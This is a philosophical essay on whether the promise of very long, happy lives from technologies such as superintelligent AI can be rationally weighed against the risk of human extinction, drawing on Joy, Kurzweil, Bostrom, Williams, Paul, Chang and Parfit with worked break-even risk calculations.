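# Whether technology's promise of happiness and very long life can be rationally weighed against the survival of humanity

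## What is being weighed against what?

Some technologies could give people much longer, healthier and richer lives, but could also end the human species. Genetic engineering may lead to cures for most diseases, but it may also enable a small group to make a new plague. Artificial intelligence far beyond the human level might stop ageing, or it might kill everyone. Philosophers, economists and engineers disagree about whether anyone can rationally weigh such gains against extinction. Among those who think it possible, the chance of extinction they would accept ranges from close to zero to figures that most people would find shocking.

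The dispute draws on old philosophical questions: whether a longer life is a better one, what makes death bad, whether living people owe anything to people who do not yet exist, and how to choose when one possible outcome leaves nobody alive to make later choices. Much recent work uses superintelligent AI as its example, but an earlier round of the argument began in 2000 with a magazine article about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

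### The promised goods

The fullest version of the hope comes from transhumanism, a movement that wants to use technology to remake the human condition. Rubin (2008), a critic, summarised its aims in *What is the Good of Transhumanism?* as conquering disease, ending unhappiness and scarcity, and postponing death, perhaps indefinitely. Radical life extension means slowing or reversing ageing so that people live for centuries or longer. Many writers call this immortality, but here the word means only that nobody dies of ageing; people could still die from accidents or violence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) imagines treatments that regrow the neurons an Alzheimer's patient has lost, destroy every tumour cell without the suffering chemotherapy causes, and restore youthful vigour to old people.

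A longer life is not necessarily a happier one, and some advocates care more about happiness. In *SUPERINTELLIGENCE, SUPERLONGEVITY, and SUPERHAPPINESS*, a manifesto of July 2026, Pearce proposes using genetic selection and editing to raise people's inborn baseline mood until varying degrees of bliss replace the present mixture of pleasure and pain. Pearce concedes that these goods conflict, because a mind raised to superhuman bliss or intelligence might share so little with the original person that this person would no longer be there to enjoy it. That possibility does not trouble Pearce, but it should trouble anyone who wants to count a long and happy life as a benefit to people now alive.

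### The feared loss

On the other side of the balance stands extinction, and here the vocabulary needs care. An extinction risk is a risk that the human species dies out. Existential risk is a wider term. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, applied it to any outcome that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, divided such outcomes into four classes:

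- human extinction before the species reaches technological maturity, meaning something close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible;
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches that maturity;
- flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches it in a dismal form that nobody can repair;
- subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches it with good prospects and later loses them for ever.

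The term "existential catastrophe" is awkward for this question because it includes permanent stagnation. Bostrom accepted in 2002 that a lasting failure to develop technological civilisation would count as an existential disaster. On that definition, someone who permanently gives up a dangerous technology, and with it any chance of technological maturity, has chosen one existential catastrophe to avoid another. The definition therefore classes one option as a catastrophe before the two have been compared. Kattan (2022), in *Extinction risks and resilience*, recommends studying extinction separately, since biology gives it a precise meaning while "potential" depends on what a person finds desirable.

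Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity must die out some day, if only with the heat death of the universe, so the loss lies in dying out early. Greaves adds that human extinction need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if intelligent, sentient successors take humanity's place, but many people would still consider it one.

### Joy's essay and the replies

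In 1998 Bill Joy, a cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and came away with part of Kurzweil's forthcoming book. In it, Kurzweil foresaw people gaining near immortality by merging with robotic technology. Joy thought the book understated the danger. He then wrote an essay, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), for *Wired*, a magazine better known for its enthusiasm about new technology.

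Joy accepted that genetic engineering might cure most diseases, and that molecular "assemblers" of the kind the engineer Eric Drexler had described might make any product for no more than the cost of wood. Joy saw the danger in self-replication, because an engineered organism or a tiny robot could make copies of itself, while a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, but knowledge alone might be enough to build the new weapons, and companies were spreading that knowledge in pursuit of profit. Joy rejected defensive shields because a nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere could attack the biosphere itself. For Joy, the remaining option was "relinquishment", which meant giving up the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. The United States had unilaterally abandoned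 biological weapons, and Joy took this as proof that relinquishment was possible.

The present question comes from a sentence near the end of the essay, where Joy wrote that people should not pursue near immortality without considering "the commensurate increase in the risk of extinction". Joy made no calculation, but he cited two estimates of the danger, the philosopher John Leslie's figure of at least 30 percent for human extinction and Kurzweil's "better than even chance of making it through". He considered the risk high, and he argued that the reward was smaller than its admirers supposed, because immortality is only one utopia among several and common sense puts a limit on material needs.

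Kurzweil (2000) replied in October with *Promise and Peril*. He shared most of the fears and had helped to raise them, but he opposed giving up whole fields. He argued that a government could not cancel nanotechnology like a single project, because miniaturisation in every industry was leading to it. A ban would drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible, and people with cancer would go without treatments. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

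Two of Kurzweil's supporting arguments are weaker than they look. He wrote that people of two centuries ago would have thought it mad to live beside enough nuclear weapons to destroy all mammalian life, yet hardly anyone today would go back to their short and sickly lives. That is true, but only the survivors of such a gamble can approve of it, so their approval is poor evidence about the odds. Kurzweil also took comfort from computer viruses, whose damage he put at far below 0.1 percent of the benefit of networks. But defences against viruses improved because users survived each attack and learned from it, and Bostrom's 2002 paper lists the futility of trial and error among the distinguishing features of existential risks. Kurzweil foresaw this objection and replied that a lethal replicator would provoke a much more vigorous response, but the dispute is over whether that response would come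 in time.

*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a harsher reply from the transhumanist organisation Extropy Institute, called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". It compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and may bring an infinite reward. According to the essay, relinquishment seems the obvious choice only if it requires little sacrifice and is likely to work. The essay gave it practically no chance of working and said it would lead to billions of deaths from disease and old age, which it called the "serial extinction of humanity".

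The phrase leaves out the fact that when people die one by one, others are born and the species goes on. In 2025 there were about 132 million births and 63 million deaths, according to Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, a page based on United Nations data. The two kinds of extinction may be equally bad for each person who dies, but someone who thinks the continuation of humanity matters for a reason beyond that harm will not accept the comparison.

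Other critics, including Brown and Duguid (2000) in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, challenged Joy's forecast. They recalled the 1950s prediction of a nuclear power plant in every home, which protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties kept from coming true. They argued that Joy had the same "tunnel vision" as the enthusiasts, considering the technology but not the society around it. Their reassurance that robots could not learn in any significant way is outdated, but their more general point still holds, because the chance of disaster depends partly on what people do once they are warned.

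### The cost of declining

Refusing a dangerous technology would still leave everyone exposed to disease, ageing and other misfortunes, so Bostrom (2026) likens the choice to risky surgery for a fatal condition. At the 2025 rate of 63 million deaths a year, roughly 170,000 people die each day, the figure Bostrom uses for deaths on the path without superintelligence. Ritchie and Mathieu expect the annual number to rise as the world's population grows older. Even at the 2025 rate, some 630 million people would die during a decade's delay. That is an upper limit on the deaths the delay would cause, because even a successful technology would take time to arrive and would not prevent every death.

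Humanity also faces dangers other than AI. Kattan cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years: about 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human aims, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, and 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes together. Kattan warns that such numbers are not based on reliable statistical analysis. If they are even roughly right, giving up advanced AI would still leave a serious risk from engineered pandemics, which a successful AI might have helped to reduce.

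In the same estimates, nearly all the risk comes from human activity, which counts against the idea that every path is comparably dangerous. If humanity could somehow give up every technology of this kind, its chance of extinction in a given century would be tiny, but each person now alive would still almost certainly die. Much of the disagreement in later literature depends on which of these two facts a writer gives priority.

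### The simplest test

The usual way to compare a gamble with a safer course is by expected utility: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Let *p* be the chance that the technology brings catastrophe, *B* the value of the future if it succeeds, and *S* the value of the status quo, with all its own dangers already counted in. Give catastrophe a value of zero. Accepting the gamble is then better than declining it if

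(1 − *p*) × *B* > *S*.

Dividing both sides by *B* and rearranging gives *p* < 1 − *S*/*B*. The quantity 1 − *S*/*B* is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which accepting and declining are equally good.

Suppose the status quo, *S*, is worth 10 units and success, *B*, is worth 40. The break-even risk is then 1 − 10/40, or 75 percent. At a 50 percent risk, the gamble has an expected value of 20, twice that of declining. At 80 percent, its expected value is 8, and it is no longer worth taking. If success were worth only 11 units, the break-even risk would fall to about 9 percent. The break-even risk depends only on the ratio of *S* to *B*, so the promise of a vastly longer life has a large effect on it. As *B* grows, the break-even risk approaches 100 percent but never reaches it.

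The acceptable risk depends heavily on whether catastrophe is valued at zero. If it has a value *C* of its own, the break-even risk becomes (*B* − *S*)/(*B* − *C*). For someone who regards extinction as bad in itself, worth −110 on the same scale, that risk is 30/150. The acceptable risk therefore drops from 75 percent to 20 percent with no change in the facts about medicine or machines.

### What a rational weighing must supply

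The arithmetic is easy, but every input is disputed. Rationally weighing the promise of happiness and very long life against humanity's survival requires a common scale of value, a view of whose good counts, usable probabilities, a rule for deciding, and someone with the right to decide.

The ratio *S*/*B* makes sense only if a single scale measures both futures. That scale could be years of life, or quality-adjusted life-years, which weight each year by how good it is. Rubin doubts that such a scale can extend to beings who are no longer human, because it becomes uncertain what "healthier", "happier" and even "longer" mean for them. Long life and survival might also be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good, in which case there is no ratio to calculate.

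*B* and *S* also depend on whose good is counted. A person-affecting view judges outcomes by their effects on particular people, here usually those who already exist. An impersonal view also counts the good of possible future people, even those who will exist only because of what is chosen now. If the example included future generations who would fare equally well either way, this might add 990 units to both *B* and *S*. The gain from success would still be 30 units, but a catastrophe would destroy far more, so the break-even risk would fall from 75 percent to about 3 percent.

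The probability *p* is the chance of disaster if people go ahead. Leslie's 30 percent was an estimate of humanity's overall danger, not of how much a particular decision would add to it. Nor can *p* be a frequency, since there are no past extinctions of humanity to count. Bostrom's 2013 paper treats it as the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would hold on present evidence. In this sense, an empty cave is risky if you cannot tell whether a lion lives there. Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, thought people could not manage even this kind of estimate. In remarks in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he observed that people still cannot say whether cars have been good for society on balance, and asked how they could judge inventions that do not yet exist.

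Expected utility is the standard rule for combining values with probabilities, but some alternatives give extra weight to the worst outcomes. The philosopher Hans Jonas held that no one may gamble with humanity's existence at all.

Even a perfect calculation would not settle who may act on it. Joy quotes his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, as saying that he would gladly take a body of silicon if it let him live to 200. Hillis can accept the risk of a silicon body for himself, but a risk of extinction falls on everyone, including people who would refuse it and people too young to be asked. Joy hoped that humanity might agree, "as a species", on what to give up. Extropy Institute answered that six billion people would never agree to any such thing, but the same objection applies to getting their consent to go ahead with the technology.

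## Can the good of a much longer and happier life be measured against survival?

Calculating a break-even risk requires a number for the value of success, which Bostrom derives from mortality statistics. The average person alive today can expect to live about 40 more years. If medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07 percent, people could expect about 1,400 more. Measured in years alone, success is then worth 35 times as much as the status quo, and the break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. This calculation assumes that a person's thousandth year is as valuable as their next one, and that people today have as much reason to want the thousandth as the next. Philosophers have disputed both assumptions for half a century.

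### Williams and the elixir

In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would not be worth living for human beings. His example came from a play by Karel Čapek, in which a sixteenth-century court physician tests an elixir of life on his daughter, Elina Makropulos. Three hundred years later she has not aged, but she has become bored, cold and indifferent. She stops taking the elixir and dies. Williams thought that anyone who lived long enough would become bored in the same way, whatever their temperament or circumstances.

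The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of desire. A conditional desire is one that a person has only on the assumption of going on living, such as the desire for food or for a dental operation. A categorical desire gives a person a reason to go on living in the first place, such as the wish to see one's children grow up or to finish a novel. Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, reconstruct the argument from premises that come down to these:

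1. Given enough time, a person will satisfy or lose interest in every categorical desire.
2. Anyone who goes on living after that will either be intolerably bored or have acquired completely different categorical desires.
3. Nobody has a reason now to want a future of intolerable boredom.
4. Nobody has a reason now to want a future devoted to aims that mean nothing to them now.

It follows that nobody has a reason now to live beyond the point at which their present desires run out. The fourth premise is the least obvious, and Pereira and Timmerman support it with a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. A 20-year-old with a fatal illness has less than five years left. A new cure would give them about sixty more happy years but radically change their personality. They would come to hate the sports they now like, lose touch with their closest friends and take up projects that now seem bizarre.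 Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse.

The American philosopher John Martin Fischer has been answering Williams since 1994. In his first reply, published in Polish translation as *Dlaczego nieśmiertelność nie jest taka zła* (Fischer 2016), he distinguishes pleasures that exhaust themselves from pleasures that people can repeat. Someone who climbs Mount Whitney to conquer a fear of heights may be deeply satisfied and never want to climb again. But people who enjoy good food, music or sex keep wanting them, provided they leave enough time in between. Fischer also objects to Williams's requirement that something make boredom unthinkable at every moment of an endless life. People consider mortal lives well worth living even with long stretches of boredom and pain, and an endless life could mix friendship, work, art and pleasure as ordinary lives do.

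Shelly Kagan, who sides with Williams, holds that projects can lose their appeal even if nobody ever completes them. He thinks that after seeing billions of great works of art, a person would have got everything art has to offer. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, suspect that Kagan imagines life as a library with a fixed number of books. They reply that novelists keep writing, new diseases keep appearing, and people don't value their friends mainly for information. They also think 300 years is far too short for everyone to exhaust every reason for living, even if eternity might be long enough.

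Greene (2017), in *Value in Very Long Lives*, adds that boredom depends on how repetitive life seems, and therefore on memory. Someone who has forgotten a restaurant can enjoy it as if for the first time. If human memory remained as imperfect as it is, people might not notice that they were repeating an experience from a few hundred years earlier. Greene also points out that drugs already relieve depression without turning patients into different people, so a civilisation able to stop ageing could presumably treat boredom too. These arguments are persuasive against the claim that boredom is inevitable, but they are less reassuring about the value of a very long life, since a treatment for boredom would work just as well on someone who really had run out of worthwhile things to do.

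Neither side has much evidence. Greene quotes the philosopher Larry Temkin, who admits that his own views on the subject are speculative and should be taken "with a large grain of salt". Burley (2009), in *Immortality and Meaning*, concludes that neither side has firm grounds for its claims. Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's thesis, in which a few people with an unusual psychology could perhaps be happy living for ever, but nobody has good grounds for gambling on being one of them.

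Boredom matters less to the gamble, however, than the length of this debate suggests. The gamble offers a long life, not an endless one, and Elina Makropulos was free to stop taking the elixir. If people could likewise stop their treatments, boredom would reduce the benefit of a longer life without making it a harm. If everyone lost interest in life after 300 more years, the break-even risk would fall only from 97 to about 87 percent, because 300 years is still far more than 40. Boredom would lower that risk substantially only if it set in within a few decades.

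Williams's other worry, that the distant future would belong to somebody with unrecognisable aims, can change the result much more. Suppose a person's reason to care about a future year shrinks by 3 percent for each year it lies ahead. Forty years then count as about 23.5 years, and 1,400 years as only about 33. The break-even risk drops to roughly 30 percent, even if the person never gets bored.

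How fast should such concern fade? Sophie-Grace Chappell compares a long life to a rope, in which each project is a thread of limited length but the threads overlap. Pereira and Timmerman cite Marya Schechtman's reply that a person can lose their identity slowly as well as quickly. They also report David Benatar's objection, which seems to me the hardest for Williams to answer.

 

Young children have none of the aims they will have as adults. As a child, one of the two authors wanted to be a professional footballer and had no idea what a philosopher was. It would be absurd to conclude that such a child had no reason to grow up. A fade of 3 percent a year has a milder version of the same result, since it gives a six-year-old only about a fifth as much reason to care about the year she turns sixty as about the coming one. Anyone who finds that too little should accept a slower fade, which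 makes the prize larger.

### A complete life at seventy

Some people would put the limit much earlier than Williams did. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living far beyond seventy makes nobody significantly better off, just as a full cup can hold no more water.

Bostrom relates this to the "fair innings" argument in health ethics, which he traces to the philosopher John Harris and a 1997 paper by the health economist Alan Williams. It holds that people who die young miss out on a fair share of life, so those who have not yet had a normal lifespan should come first when care is scarce. Because the argument is about fairness between people, a fair innings would presumably grow if living to 500 became normal. Supporters of fair innings can therefore welcome life extension, and Harris, in *Intimations of Immortality*, expects people whose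 bodies could repair the damage of ageing to live much longer and healthier lives. The full cup view is about what a further year is worth to the person who lives it, which does not change when other people live longer.

If the view is correct, most of the benefit disappears. Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years is roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth, 73, and the median age of the world's population, a little over 30. The average person can therefore expect to live to about 73 anyway, which is long enough to gain nearly all the good a life can hold, and the other 1,360 years add almost nothing. The remaining benefits are the gain for those who would otherwise die early and any improvement in the quality of life. If success made each year twice as good, the break-even risk for the average person would be about 50 percent. With no improvement in quality, it would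 be close to zero.

The losses would also fall unevenly. People over seventy would have little to lose from a catastrophe, while the young could lose decades that count in full. Bostrom accepts that someone who held this view and gave priority to the worse off would want to wait considerably longer before taking the risk.

Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks it confuses age with what usually comes with age. At present, old people often live with several illnesses, pain, loneliness and the deaths of friends, so more years of this kind understandably have limited appeal. If they were restored to youthful health and had their friends and family around them, they might have as much to look forward to as children do. He also cites a 1998 study in which researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds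 would give up a month at most. People answering on a patient's behalf underestimated this reluctance, and the patients still alive a year later would give up even less.

The study is good evidence against the view that years after seventy add nothing to a life, since these patients were well past that age, ill, and still unwilling to give up more than a few weeks. It is much weaker evidence about the value of a 300th year. A more moderate position is that each extra year adds something, but less than the one before, as each extra dollar does for a rich person. Economists make this assumption in their models of acceptable risk.

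### Happiness by design

The quality of the extra years may matter as much as their number. Pearce's programme for abolishing suffering would raise that quality as far as biology permits. In the 1998 version that Rubin discusses, Pearce argues that people have a moral obligation to seek lasting euphoria for themselves and to rebuild nature so that every creature capable of suffering can share it, including the mice that cats now torture. On this account, happiness is a state of the brain, and it makes no essential difference whether it comes from loving a person, loving a computer program that stimulates the right nerve centres, a sunny temperament or a drug. Pearce considered a combination of programmed euphoria and virtual reality "an awesomely good prospect".

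Robert Nozick had already described something similar in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), as an argument against the idea that only experience matters. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. While floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, they would believe that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought that people would refuse to plug in for life, for three reasons. They want to do certain things, not only to have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is not courageous, kind or witty. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

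The thought experiment is weaker evidence than it once seemed. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed it by asking students to imagine that they had always lived in such a machine and to say whether they wanted to leave. Close to half chose to stay, so people may resist entering Nozick's machine partly because they are attached to the lives they already have. But the rest chose to leave lives they had no complaint about, which is hard to explain if people care only about how their lives feel.

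Nozick's objection counts directly against Pearce's virtual worlds, but less against raising people's baseline mood, since a person with a higher baseline could still have real friends, write real novels and feel worse when things went wrong. Rubin argues that Pearce's premises nevertheless keep leading to a "wirehead" future, in which people stimulate their own brains and do little else. Pearce suggested that advanced aliens have not come to relieve our suffering because blissful beings lack the motive to travel through space. If bliss weakens the motive for inconvenient work, it could also make humanity less able to protect itself.

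Another defect of a scale that measures only suffering is that it would rank an empty world equal to a world of bliss, since extinction also ends suffering. To prefer the world of bliss, one must count happiness as a good in itself. If achievement, character and contact with reality also have value, as Nozick argued, then raising everyone's mood tenfold would not make their lives ten times as good.

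### A life nobody has tried

All these estimates assume that people can judge a radically different life before living it. The American philosopher L. A. Paul doubts this. *Transformative Experience* (Paul, 2014) asks readers to imagine a single chance to become a vampire, with benefits including immortality, speed and strength. These vampires drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals, so they have no human victims. All your friends and relatives have already become vampires, and they tell you it is wonderful. But they are judging as vampires, and you do not know whether their enthusiasm is any guide for a human being.

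In Paul's sense, an experience is transformative if people cannot know what it is like until they have had it and it also changes what they care about. Paul argues that a rational choice between ways of living requires assigning a value to what each would be like. Nobody can do this before a transformative experience, because they don't yet know what it is like. A review of Paul's book *Transformative Experience* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* calls this the argument from radical ignorance. Paul's solution is to choose for the sake of discovering what the new life is like. That is a weak reason to put eight billion people at risk, though it may be a good enough reason to become a parent.

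Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, call Paul's original argument fallacious. They grant that her later work presents a real challenge to decision theory, but they attribute the challenge to problems that were already familiar, not to the novelty of the experience. People can have some idea how good or bad an experience would be without knowing what it is like, as they do with being eaten by a shark.

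Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, would rather change the theory to accommodate Paul's cases. If you do not know how much you would value an outcome, you can treat that value as one more uncertain fact, give each possible value a probability and take the weighted average. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that you could enjoy all 1,400 years, and a 90 percent chance that you would get nothing from any year after the usual 40. The expected value is 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40, or 176 years, so the break-even risk is about 77 percent. Gorman may be right that no one should expect to enjoy immortality, but by expected utility, a small chance of enjoying it can still justify a large risk.

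This method is only as reliable as the probabilities it uses, and the evidence for them is weaker here than in Paul's examples. Prospective parents can ask other parents, and someone considering becoming a vampire can ask people who already have, but nobody has lived for 300 years. On the other hand, people would reach that age one year at a time and could change their minds on the way. A sudden redesign of mood or intelligence would be much closer to Paul's case, because the person deciding whether to go back would already have different preferences. Extinction differs from both because it cannot be tried first and would leave nobody to reverse it.

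### Neither better nor equal

Even with a perfect knowledge of both goods, a person might be unable to rank them. The philosopher Ruth Chang uses what is known as the small-improvement argument to show that two things can fail to be equally good although neither is better. To apply it here, set probabilities aside and compare two futures that are certain. In the first, everyone now alive has 500 healthy and happy years, but they have no more children and humanity ends with them. In the second, everyone now alive has an ordinary life, and humanity continues for hundreds of thousands of years. The argument then runs as follows:

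1. After careful thought, a person judges that neither future is better than the other.
2. If the two were equally good, any improvement to the first would make it the better one, just as an extra gram tips a balanced scale.
3. One more healthy and happy year for everyone is an improvement to the first future.
4. The person still does not judge the improved version, with its 501 years, to be better than the continuation of humanity.
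5. So the two original futures were not equally good, and by the first step neither was better.

Many people will stop at the first step. Someone who cares a great deal about future generations will say the second future is better, and someone who cares only about people now alive will choose the first. (How much humanity's continuation is worth, apart from the lives of those who would die, is a separate question.) The goods are also easy to rank in lopsided cases. If the first future offered only one extra afternoon of life, almost everyone would prefer the second. Chang uses such cases to argue that the goods are comparable even in less lopsided ones. In her view, they then stand in a fourth relation, besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par".

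Ignorance could also explain the fourth step. In one of Chang's examples, a person chooses between a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. Someone who tastes both can hardly be mistaken about which tastes better to them. Nobody can judge a life of 500 years that way, because nobody has lived one. A failure to rank the two futures may show only that the person does not know which is better.

Another explanation, from the economist and philosopher John Broome, is that "better than" is vague. When a man is losing his hair, there is a stage at which it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that he is bald. One more hair would not settle the matter, but nobody concludes that he is in some third condition besides bald and not bald. In the same way, one more year might fail to settle whether the long lives are better than the continuation of humanity. On this account, the first step goes wrong because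 it is indeterminate, rather than false, that one future is better.

Broome also argues that vagueness must fully explain why the two futures are hard to rank. If we lengthen the lives in the first future year by year, we go from a length at which that future is clearly worse than the second to one at which, for the sake of argument, it is clearly better. If there were a middle range where the first future was definitely neither better nor worse, that range would hardly end at an exact year. Near its upper edge, it would be false that the first future is worse, but no longer false that it is better. Broome thinks this difference alone would make the first future better, so the edge would not be vague after all. Since the edges plainly are vague, he concludes there is no definite middle range.

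Critics such as Erik Carlson reject the step from "false that it is worse, and not false that it is better" to "better". Chang instead argues that when a case is merely vague, people can settle it by stipulation, as an official might decide that men with fewer than a certain number of hairs count as bald. Settling a choice between two careers that way would leave something unresolved, and the same seems true of a choice between long lives and the future of the species. Such choices do feel this way, but the feeling could also come from how much is at stake.

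### Choosing without a full ranking

Calculation is still possible with gaps of this kind. In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed that if a person's preferences are incomplete but otherwise obey the axioms of expected utility, they can be represented by a set of utility functions instead of a single one. One gamble is at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. If some functions rank the first gamble higher and others rank the second higher, the person neither prefers one gamble nor is indifferent between them.

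If ordinary lives are again worth 10 units, long and happy ones 40, and the continuation of humanity a further *h*, then the status quo is worth 10 + *h*, success is worth 40 + *h*, and a catastrophe that destroys everything is worth 0. The break-even risk is therefore 30/(40 + *h*). A person who cannot settle on a value for *h*, but thinks that anything from 20 to 260 is reasonable, gets break-even risks from 50 percent down to 10 percent. They should accept a risk below 10 percent and refuse one above 50 percent, but in between, neither choice is better by their own values. At a risk of 30 percent, raising the value of long and happy lives from 40 to 41 units would leave them as undecided as before, as in Chang's argument.

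Even within that range, some sequences of choices are irrational. Imagine a government that plans to go ahead with a technology under strict safeguards. It then adopts a ban instead, which it regards as neither better nor worse. Later it drops the ban and goes ahead without safeguards, which again seems neither better nor worse than the ban. Each decision was permissible, but the government has ended up with a plan that is worse than its first one by every standard it accepts. To avoid this, people with incomplete preferences have to remember which options they have turned down.

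If survival had absolute priority, no gain in the length or happiness of life could make up for any loss of survival. This ranking is coherent when outcomes are certain, but it has unacceptable results under risk, because almost anything people do on a large scale slightly changes the chance of extinction. Suppose a vaccine programme would save ten million lives, but its laboratory work would raise the chance of extinction by one in a trillion and nothing else in the programme would offset that increase. Absolute priority would forbid the programme. Lives, health and happiness would matter only when two options carried exactly the same risk of extinction, which practically never happens. Giving absolute priority to the long lives of present people would be no better, since it would sacrifice all later generations to give present people one more day of life.

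Giving survival priority only above a certain level of risk does not solve the problem. If the threshold were one in a million, a thousand separate projects, each just below it, could together bring a risk of nearly one in a thousand. John Rawls gave basic liberties strict priority over economic gains, but a society can come close to guaranteeing those liberties to everyone. Nobody can guarantee humanity's survival, so some further reduction in risk would always take precedence over every other good. A ban on gambling with humanity's existence, like the one Jonas defended, therefore needs a different justification.

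## What would be lost in extinction besides the lives of those who die?

In the last example, the break-even risk ranged from 10 to 50 percent, depending on *h*, the worth of humanity's continuation apart from the lives of those who would die. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the best-known argument that this worth is enormous. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the 99 percent war. He expected most people to think the reverse, because nearly all the deaths already occur in the 99 percent war.

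Parfit's reason was that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history lasted a day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second. A war that killed everyone would end this history rather than interrupt it. The argument assumes that the survivors of the lesser war would recover. One percent of today's population is about 82 million people, and if they were likely to die out within a few generations, the difference in how bad the two wars are would be much smaller than Parfit thought.

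Parfit expected support from two groups with very different values. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of the happiness that future people would have had. Others care little about the sum of happiness and much more about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods", such as science, art and progress towards a just world. They would regret the loss of the highest achievements in these areas, which Parfit expected in future centuries. These losses need not be equally large. Happiness keeps adding up as long as there are happy people, but if art and justice reached their height in 500 years, extinction a century later would destroy much less of what the second group values.

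In a late paper, Parfit imagined that people discover a way to live for a thousand years that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. Parfit thought it a deep mistake to see nothing wrong with this, given what later generations could have achieved. Nobody in the story dies early or unwillingly, so if the ending is bad, the reason must involve the absence of later people.

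### The happiness of people who will never exist

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more well-being, added up over everyone who ever lives. Extinction is then terrible because it prevents so many good lives. But the total view also allows other gains to outweigh this loss. Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, argues that large enough gains for the present generation could do so, even if humanity would otherwise have gone on living well for a long time.

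If Bostrom's estimate of 1,400 years is right, each of eight billion people would live about 1,360 years longer than they can now expect. A population that stayed at eight billion would live the same total number of years in 1,360 years of ordinary history. An exchange like Parfit's would therefore make up for the loss of 1,360 years of history if all years are equally good, or about 14,000 years if the long-lived people's years were ten times as good as ordinary ones. *Homo sapiens* has already existed for some 300,000 years, so anyone who expects it to last as long again should reject the exchange, even without counting the larger populations that may come.

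Estimates of the loss differ widely because they count different people. Matthew Rendall, of the University of Nottingham, cites the American judge Richard Posner, who in 2004 put the cost of extinction "very conservatively" at $600 trillion. That is less than $100,000 for each of the roughly 6.4 billion people then alive, which hardly covers the value of their own lives. Rendall also cites an estimate that a war killing everyone would be about a million times worse than one killing 99 percent.

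The total view also has well-known problems. Toby Handfield, in *A good exit*, mentions the "repugnant conclusion", that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one in which everybody flourishes. The philosopher Owen Clifton applies a similar point to extinction. Most people think losing a utopian future would be terrible but losing a dystopian one would not. Yet a big enough dystopia could contain more net happiness than a utopia, and on the total view losing the dystopia would then be worse.

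### Humanity as something worth preserving

Many philosophers also reject the idea that anyone has a duty to create happy people. A couple have a strong reason not to conceive a child who they know would suffer terribly, but they wrong nobody by deciding against having a child who they know would be happy. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the procreation asymmetry. Johann Frick explains it by comparison with promises. People have a reason to keep the promises they make, but no reason to make extra promises just so as to keep them. Likewise, people have reason to make others happy if those others exist, but this gives them no reason to create more people.

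If Frick is right, the duty to prevent extinction cannot come from a duty to add happy lives. Jeff McMahan has tried to discredit the asymmetry. If he succeeded, the happy lives that extinction would prevent would again count as part of the loss. Roberts (2025) examines McMahan's two most compelling arguments in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* and argues that neither quite succeeds.

Frick argues in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, as a natural wonder, a great work of art or a culture may be. The fitting response to such a thing is to want it to survive and flourish. This does not require wanting as many people as possible, just as someone who values tigers need not want as many tigers as possible. Frick accepts that the reason to preserve humanity could be overridden if future lives were bad enough,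 but he does not say how much humanity's final value counts against the good of particular people. People accept small risks to reefs and old cities in return for large benefits, and on Frick's account, humanity may differ from these mainly in having greater value.

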